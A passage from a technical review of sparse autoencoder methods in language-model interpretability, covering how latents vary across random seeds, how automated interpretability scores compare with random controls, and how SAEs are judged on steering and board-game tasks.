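The number of latents is a poor estimate of how many concepts a model has, which is another reason to distrust the 2022 figure of 100,000. Splitting, combinations and continuous features can all raise the count, while a narrow dictionary leaves concepts out. According to Bussmann and colleagues, the stitching work found that only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts when the dictionary doubles in size.

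A missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, either. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements in a wider SAE that were missing from a narrower one for the same model. A wider dictionary can also mislead, because absorption can make it seem that the model doesn't apply a concept to some cases. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words that fired on "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily" because another had taken over. Someone who looked only at the wider SAE might conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

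For a concept with labelled examples, a linear probe is a better test of whether the information is in the model's activations. On the first-letter task, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tried Gemma Scope SAEs of two widths and found none whose latents matched the probe.

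## Which random seed to trust

Two SAEs of the same type, width and sparsity, trained on the same data, can learn quite different latents if their random seeds differ. One may have a latent for a concept that the other lacks. Someone with several runs must therefore pick one, combine them, or check each finding against all of them.

### Matching latents between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' latents twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least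 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one run. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one run were still missing from all eight others. Many of these were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The latent it was paired with in another SAE fired on single characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret.

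The fraction of latents shared between seeds fell as the SAEs got wider or $k$ got larger, and it rose with more training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a full list of the features the model uses. Each run lacks interpretable latents that other runs find, which is good evidence that a single run is incomplete but weaker evidence that no true list exists, because each run could have found a different part of it.

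Sharing a seed across SAEs can also make layers look more alike than they are. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so some of the apparent continuity between layers probably came from the shared starting weights.

### Agreement as a selection criterion

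Song and colleagues replied in May 2025 that high agreement is achievable and that researchers should use it to compare SAEs and choose their settings. They measure agreement with the pairwise MCC, which they get by training the same SAE from several seeds and averaging the MCC over every pair of dictionaries. In the version published at ACL 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), they ask researchers to report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and warn that consistent latents can still give a false account of the model.

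The theoretical argument starts from the spark condition. A dictionary meets it if two different combinations of at most $k$ directions never produce the same activation. An existing theorem covers two dictionaries that meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct the same data with $k$ latents per input. Given enough suitable data, the two must be identical except for the order and scaling of their directions. TopK SAEs suit the theorem because they enforce the limit of $k$ on every input.

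This guarantee is a long way from practice. The theorem needs a particular set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples for a dictionary of width $n$. That comes to about 940,000 for 16 latents with $k=3$, and about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents with $k=20$. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the simple encoder in most SAEs may be unable to find the sparse descriptions that such theorems assume.

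Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between seeds tracks recovery of the true features, using synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active on each input. A TopK SAE with the correct width and $k$ reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, and an L1 SAE reached 0.63. For both types, agreement rose and fell with recovery during training. This is the main evidence that agreement between seeds can be used as a substitute for ground truth.

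This result is weaker evidence that TopK is better than L1. The features' strengths followed a normal distribution, so half were negative. The TopK encoder in the theory allows negative values, but an ordinary latent can't take them and would need a second latent pointing the opposite way. The L1 SAE may also have learned very little, since sixteen random directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 by the same formula.

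Runs can agree poorly even when their latents are good. When the autoencoder was too wide, with 160 latents for 80 features, the MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the MCC between runs was only 0.77. Each run had several near-copies of a feature, and the copies differed between runs.

On language models, Song and colleagues reported these scores, using for each type of SAE the sparsity that gave the highest agreement:

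| Type | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

When two matched latents had similar directions, their descriptions were usually similar too. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

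### Why the two studies disagree about TopK

The scores of 42% and 0.82 come from the same language model, but little else about them is the same:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | share of latents that pass a cutoff | average similarity |
| Directions compared | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Layer | sixth, MLP | eighth, residual stream |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
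| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |

The matching rule can greatly change how many latents have a counterpart. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied two rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found counterparts for 48% of latents when they required only a decoder similarity above 0.7, but for 1.7% under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

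The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 83% of the matched pairs in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a decoder similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used narrower SAEs than Paulo and Belrose, and chose $k$ to maximise agreement. Width matters a lot. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports matches between seeds for 92% of latents at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768, although the widest SAE also had twice as many active latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports matches for 93% of latents in an SAE with only 15 latents. Training length can't explain the gap, because longer training raises agreement and Paulo and Belrose trained for longer.

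The studies also rank L1 and TopK in opposite orders. Dead latents may explain this, since they are unlikely to match anything in another run. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many dead or rarely active latents, all of which count towards the average.

### Stable latents and shared subspaces

An average over two or three runs can't show whether a particular latent is reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. For each latent in one run, they estimated the probability of reappearance as the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called latents stable if this probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

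Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface features of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often represented phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction and measured the effect on explained variance and the model's next-token loss. To account for the difference in firing rates, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still worsened both measures much more. Removing even a large number of unstable latents did only modest damage.

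But unstable latents are more than noise. As a group, their directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also captured those in other runs well. Different runs therefore seem to describe the same region of activation space with different directions.

For example, suppose one SAE has three latents in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But each latent's nearest counterpart is 60° away, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match at a cutoff of 0.7 even though both SAEs represent the same plane.

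To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary that contains them breaks the condition whenever $k$ is 2 or more. Instability can therefore occur even when a true set of features exists. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that this causes every unstable latent in a real model.

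More training did not remove the problem. The unstable share fell early on, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### More agreement from fewer latents

Jedryszek and Crook tried to raise agreement between seeds by adding a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents found in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% under the strict rule. However, about 90% of the latents died. At $k=40$, about 1,700 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

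They suspect the penalty works mostly by finding a better dictionary size. A comparison with an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left that to future work.

The penalty also seemed to improve steering, raising the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, these rates cover only latents with a valid description. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled latents had one; with it, only 185 of 300 did. If the other 115 count as failures, the second rate drops to 8.0%. The latents with valid descriptions may be better for steering than before, but a randomly chosen live latent is hardly more useful.

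### Findings that outlast individual latents

A finding about what a model does might hold across seeds even if the latents change. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three SAEs from different seeds on each of several small neural networks that had been trained to solve physics equations, such as the heat equation. Only 1–2% of latents had a match across seeds with a similarity above 0.7. Yet for all six equations, removing a latent that tracked a physical quantity had a more concentrated effect on the solution than removing a principal component, a direction chosen for how much variance it explains. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the domain for the latents, compared with 59% for the principal components.

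The paper concludes that the localised effects belong to the network and not to a particular SAE. The finding recurred across separately trained networks, but the paper measured its variation only between those networks, not between SAE seeds on the same network. By the paper's own definition, similar latents that did not track the quantity had even more concentrated effects for four of the six equations. The results therefore support only the claim that SAE latents tend to act locally, which is less interesting than a result about latents for physical quantities.

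In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly tested the effect of changing the SAE seed, using two vision models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

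Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because the latents may fire on different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Li combines direction and firing in one formula for the relative squared error from substituting one latent for the other:

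$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the latents' values across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. To meet Li's limit of 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with the usual minimum similarity of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire on exactly the same inputs. The formula applies to the latents' own layer, but it correctly predicted the result at the model's output for nearly 99% or more of pairs. The usual cutoff is therefore too low to show that two latents are interchangeable.

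### What selection by agreement favours

Runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. In the earlier example with two correlated features and one active latent, the lowest error came from tilting each latent by about 36 degrees. Every run that reached this minimum would learn the same two wrong directions, so the pairwise MCC would be 1 even though each latent would have a similarity of only 0.81 with its true feature.

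Something similar may happen on real models, because agreement tends to favour small values of $k$. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK at $k=20$, the lowest value they tried. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, agreement was highest at $k=80$, although they also tried 160 and 320. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 for that layer to be 200 to 250, though their SAEs were half as wide, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, someone choosing $k$ by agreement could easily end up with latents that mix features.

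Song and colleagues claim that agreement between runs can identify the best $k$, because values that are too low or too high both reduce it. Their supporting experiment found that recovery of the true features peaked at the correct $k$, but it didn't measure agreement. It also had eight active features in eight dimensions, where the spark condition can't hold. In the same appendix, they warn that a low $k$ can produce high agreement even when recovery is incomplete.

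Agreement can favour a type of SAE that reconstructs poorly, too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2 at the same width:

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 4% | 60% |

Choosing by stability alone would give the L1 SAE, which has the worst reconstruction. Comparing stability is more useful among SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, where JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as TopK with $k=80$. Agreement between seeds also passed a basic test: the share of stable latents fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

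Keeping only the latents that recur across seeds favours common features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for those that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. They warn that this bias could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups or languages with little training text. Researchers might also miss a rare latent for deception.

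### Using several runs

Picking the run with the lowest loss is simple, and the comparison is fair because all the runs have the same settings. It can rule out a run that got stuck in a poor solution. But the run with the lowest loss can still have a dictionary that mixes features, and choosing one run discards any good latents that appear only in the others.

Keeping the latents that several runs share makes better use of the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The method needed only a modest number of source runs. Some latents became less stable during training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. This is a good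 way to build a dictionary for others to reuse, provided they don't treat it as complete.

For a claim about the model, it is usually best to repeat the analysis with each seed. If removing the latents for dangerous requests makes the model refuse less in every run, the result doesn't depend on the seed, even if the latents differ. This takes more work because someone has to find and interpret the relevant latents each time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, but also notes that combining runs takes extra compute. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a steady estimate of average agreement, though rare latents may need more. It also helps to vary L0 and width, since a bad value for either can cause the same error in every seed.

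Repeating the analysis with another seed matters most for claims that a model lacks a feature, because the new run may learn a latent that the first run did not.

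## Interpretability scores and how random controls perform on them

A latent can recur across seeds without being interpretable. Researchers mostly check interpretability with automated scores, and SAEs trained on language models often score around 0.9 out of 1. Two studies applied such scores to SAEs that should do badly. In one, the SAEs were trained on networks with random weights, and in the other, some parts of the SAEs were random or nearly random. Many of these SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

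### How the scoring works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version of the procedure:

1. Pick 200 latents at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 of the texts on which it fires most strongly, and have a language model write a short description.
3. Put together 100 test texts: 50 on which the latent fires, at various strengths, and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
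4. Give a second language model the description, and ask it which texts activate the latent.
5. Score the latent by the share of correct answers, and average over latents.

Half the test texts activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.5. Even with a score of 0.9, most of the judge's picks can be wrong on ordinary text, where the latent may fire much less often. Suppose it fires on one text in 1,000, and the judge is right 90% of the time both on texts that activate it and on texts that don't. Among 1,000 ordinary texts, the judge would wrongly pick about 100 and usually find the one that activates the latent, so only about 1% of its picks would be right.

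Using random texts for the other half also lets overly broad descriptions pass. For example, "Arabic text" would pass for a latent that fires only on Arabic poetry, because few random texts contain any Arabic. Anthropic's contrastive evaluation avoids this by using closely matched sentences.

Other versions change the judge's task. In "fuzzing", the judge is given texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on them. In "simulation", the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, which is a more demanding test but takes a lot of compute.

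### Human ratings

People can also rate latents, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had them do to compare gated SAEs with ordinary L1 SAEs. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma 7B. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. All the raters were co-authors or their colleagues, and had interpreted latents before.

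When the answers were scored as 2, 1 and 0, the gated SAEs averaged 0.13 higher, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 that the paper calls 90% in one place and 95% in another. A test of whether the gated latents were more interpretable just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), and Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable.

The study was too small to support much more than that. Halving the interval would take about four times as many ratings, or nearly 1,400. Only one person rated each latent, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. There was also weak evidence that some raters were more generous than others. The human test was easier than the automated one in one respect, because nobody checked whether the raters' explanations predicted where the latents fired.

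### SAEs trained on random networks

A latent can be easy to describe because of a pattern in the text, even if the model has learned nothing about that pattern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

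- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a control, in which each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred.

The control should fail because its input contains no information about which token is which. The two versions with re-randomized weights and the untrained model have that information, but they have learned nothing about how to process it.

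Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with $k=32$ and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. Sixteen latents sampled from the trained network scored between 0.63 and 0.99. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks.

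The scores were better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones when the models were small. For Pythia-70M, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The latents themselves did differ, since many in the random networks fired on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks. It was generally lower in random networks, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

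Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because it was also high in the control, where latents fired on unrelated tokens. One would have to look for latents that score well on both measures.

A random network can easily produce latents for single tokens. If an input is a sum of a few token directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, the list of active items, so an SAE may still be able to recover $z$. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more. Either way, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, but its high score is not evidence that the network learned something.

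A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. Some of the published examples suggest that a description needn't be good to score well. One latent in a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about nouns for people or entities with authority.

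The scores can also fail to reflect large differences between SAEs trained on the same network. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues compared their usual SAEs with much smaller ones that had twice as many latents as dimensions and $k=4$. The small SAEs had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered but similar interpretability scores, so those scores alone would have given little reason to avoid them when choosing $k$ or the width.

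### Missing features at the true L0

Korznikov and colleagues first used synthetic data, where they could check the learned dictionary against the true features. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active on each input. The SAEs had the correct settings of 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The features fired independently, so the data lacked the correlations that cause mixing at a low L0.

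A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained roughly 70% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others:

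| Type | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

These SAEs explained about as much variance as Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B did at an L0 of 40, so poor reconstruction would not be a reason to reject them. Reconstruction error also gives no reason to prefer TopK here, although TopK found about five times as many features.

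The SAEs mainly found the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half the features, but perhaps only about 1% of occurrences. That may be acceptable for some purposes, but it would be a poor result for someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour.

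These results also limit what one can expect from finding the right L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, with 50 features in 100 dimensions, BatchTopK learned every feature at the true L0. With 32 features per dimension, it learned almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its fixed limit on every input leaves less room for other solutions, but didn't test this.

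Reconstruction was more informative on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At $k=20$, it ranked the four types in the same order as recovery, measured by MMCS:

| Type | Explained variance | MMCS with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Better reconstruction at the same L0 can indicate a better dictionary, but high explained variance alone does not. BatchTopK at $k=100$ explained 89% of the variance with an MMCS of only 0.49.

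### Three partly random controls

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when each latent fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Only its threshold and decoder direction are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

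They used one layer of Llama 3 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B, with 32 latents per dimension and 500 million training tokens.

The tests covered reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. One causal edit, for example, replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". This should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

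The paper's headline is that the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control got all three of these scores. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
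| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing, but its edits were only slightly better than doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing but was worse at probing. Its interpretability score was 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90.

The editing results on the other two layers are weak evidence about the controls. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, barely better than an edit that does nothing, so the controls had little room to score lower.

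Compared with its controls, TopK did no better than the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models, but this doesn't follow. If these metrics can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, similar scores can't show that TopK's dictionary is bad.

### What the controls can still learn

One objection to these controls is that each trains the rest of the SAE normally. This matters most for interpretability and probing scores, which depend on when latents fire and therefore on the encoder. The frozen-decoder control still trains the encoder, so its good scores are not very surprising.

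The frozen encoder is a better control for these two metrics, and it did worse, with a probing score 0.08 below the trained SAE's. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so its average couldn't have exceeded 0.79 even if all of those had perfect scores. Still, surprisingly many latents with random encoder directions were fairly interpretable. With a high threshold, a latent fires only on the inputs furthest along its direction, and those inputs may have something in common by chance. Probing also picks the best latent for each concept from more than 70,000, which raises a random dictionary's score.

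The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still move its directions toward true features. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If that component lies along a true feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction.

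Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature. The control therefore can't represent an arbitrary feature exactly, but it could still learn a good deal about it.

They also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives the largest possible length of the learned part:

| Minimum similarity to start | Learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
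|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Removing the last 0.31 reduces explained variance and causal editing performance much more than all the earlier restrictions did. Small learned changes to the directions therefore seem to account for much of the performance on these two measures. The limit barely affects probing results, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder directions.

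The other objection is that small gaps may matter. An interpretability score of 0.87 instead of 0.90 means 30% more wrong predictions. With three seeds per SAE, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. These results suggest that training improves these scores, and that "match" is too strong a word for several of the controls.

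But this objection doesn't help much with choosing between two SAEs. Ordinary SAEs often differ from each other no more than a trained SAE differs from a control. The two Qwen3-8B SAEs with L0s of 86 and 170, for example, differed by 0.002 in interpretability and 0.035 in probing. If replacing learned directions with mostly random ones lowers the interpretability score by only 0.02, a gain of 0.01 from a new sparsity setting is weak evidence of a better dictionary.

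Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment of SAEs. They recommend training all three controls with any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each metric, with several seeds where possible. These comparisons would also help in choosing settings. If the gap in probing disappears at some L0, a good probing score at that L0 gives little information about the learned directions.

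### Interpretability and steering

Interpretability scores might still be useful if they predicted how well an SAE works in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five types of SAE at six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820), with a width of about 16,000.

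For each SAE, 100 latents were used to steer the model while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that if two of these SAEs are picked at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. That is not often enough to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability with any confidence.

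The correlation between interpretability and steering depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With 15 SAEs at each level, only the correlation at 50 is clearly different from zero. For gated SAEs the estimate was −0.20. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that a good L0 is often around 200, interpretability is a weak guide to steering in the range where one would want to use it.

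A weak relationship between a latent's interpretability score and how well it steers the model makes sense. The score depends on when the latent fires, but steering uses its decoder direction, which may mix several concepts or have little effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues then looked for latents with large effects by amplifying each one and measuring how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the best group of high-effect latents from each SAE at least doubled the average score on every model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing the best group after seeing how each one steered.

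They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes once one selects such latents, citing a correlation of −0.069. But this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score from selection, not the final score. An SAE that already steers well may have a smaller percentage gain because its starting score is higher. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection.

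### Latents that fail to fire

The usual score is also barely affected when a latent misses cases it should cover. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a latent for harmful requests fires on only half of those texts. Then one random text in 2,000 contains a harmful request that the latent misses, so a test with 50 random texts has only about a 1 in 40 chance of including such a case. The other half of the test can't include any, since it contains only texts on which the latent fires.

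The sensitivity test from Tian and colleagues can catch this, because it checks whether a latent fires on new texts like those that activate it. A language model writes the new texts from examples, without a description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

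In a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 107 and a million latents, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9 and met the test's other requirements. Of these, only 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and only 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Most interpretable latents were therefore also fairly reliable, but the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was just 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from noise in the interpretability scores, since latents with low scores but high sensitivity mostly looked interpretable on inspection.

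The drop in average sensitivity in wider SAEs matters more for choosing settings than these individual failures do. According to Tian and colleagues, interpretability scores in SAEBench improve with width, so selecting for interpretability would favour wider SAEs, while selecting for sensitivity would favour narrower ones. Sensitivity also tended to rise with L0. Absorption is more common in wide SAEs and at low L0, which may explain part of both sensitivity trends.

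### The latents that score well

Latents with simple triggers tend to get higher automated scores. A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the network has learned anything. Abstract latents are harder to describe, and scores may be lower where they are more common. Heap and colleagues found that scores generally fell in later layers in the trained versions of the smaller Pythia models. Latents in earlier layers may simply be closer to individual words, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean that an SAE works better near the input.

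The scores also favour narrow latents over general ones. If a latent for harmful requests splits into ten latents for particular kinds of harmful request, each may be easier to describe than the original, and the average score can rise even if some harmful requests activate none of them. Choosing the SAE with the highest score may therefore make a model look like a collection of word and topic detectors with few general concepts, and may show little about how those detectors affect the model's output.

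## Selection by performance on a task with known answers

Someone who wants an SAE for a particular job can test how well it does that job without settling whether its latents match the true features. For example, to choose an SAE for detecting harmful requests, one can label some requests and keep the SAE whose latents best separate the harmful ones from the rest. This test has known answers, unlike reconstruction error or an interpretability score, but it covers only the concepts that someone thought to label.

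### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models were trained only on lists of moves, but linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations) can recover almost the whole board from their activations. A good SAE should therefore have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts, one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares.

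The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages these latents' F1 scores. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of a latent's firings that are correct and $R$ is the share of cases on which it fires.
- **Board reconstruction** uses only latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact. It predicts the board from the ones that fire, and takes the F1 score of those predictions on new games.

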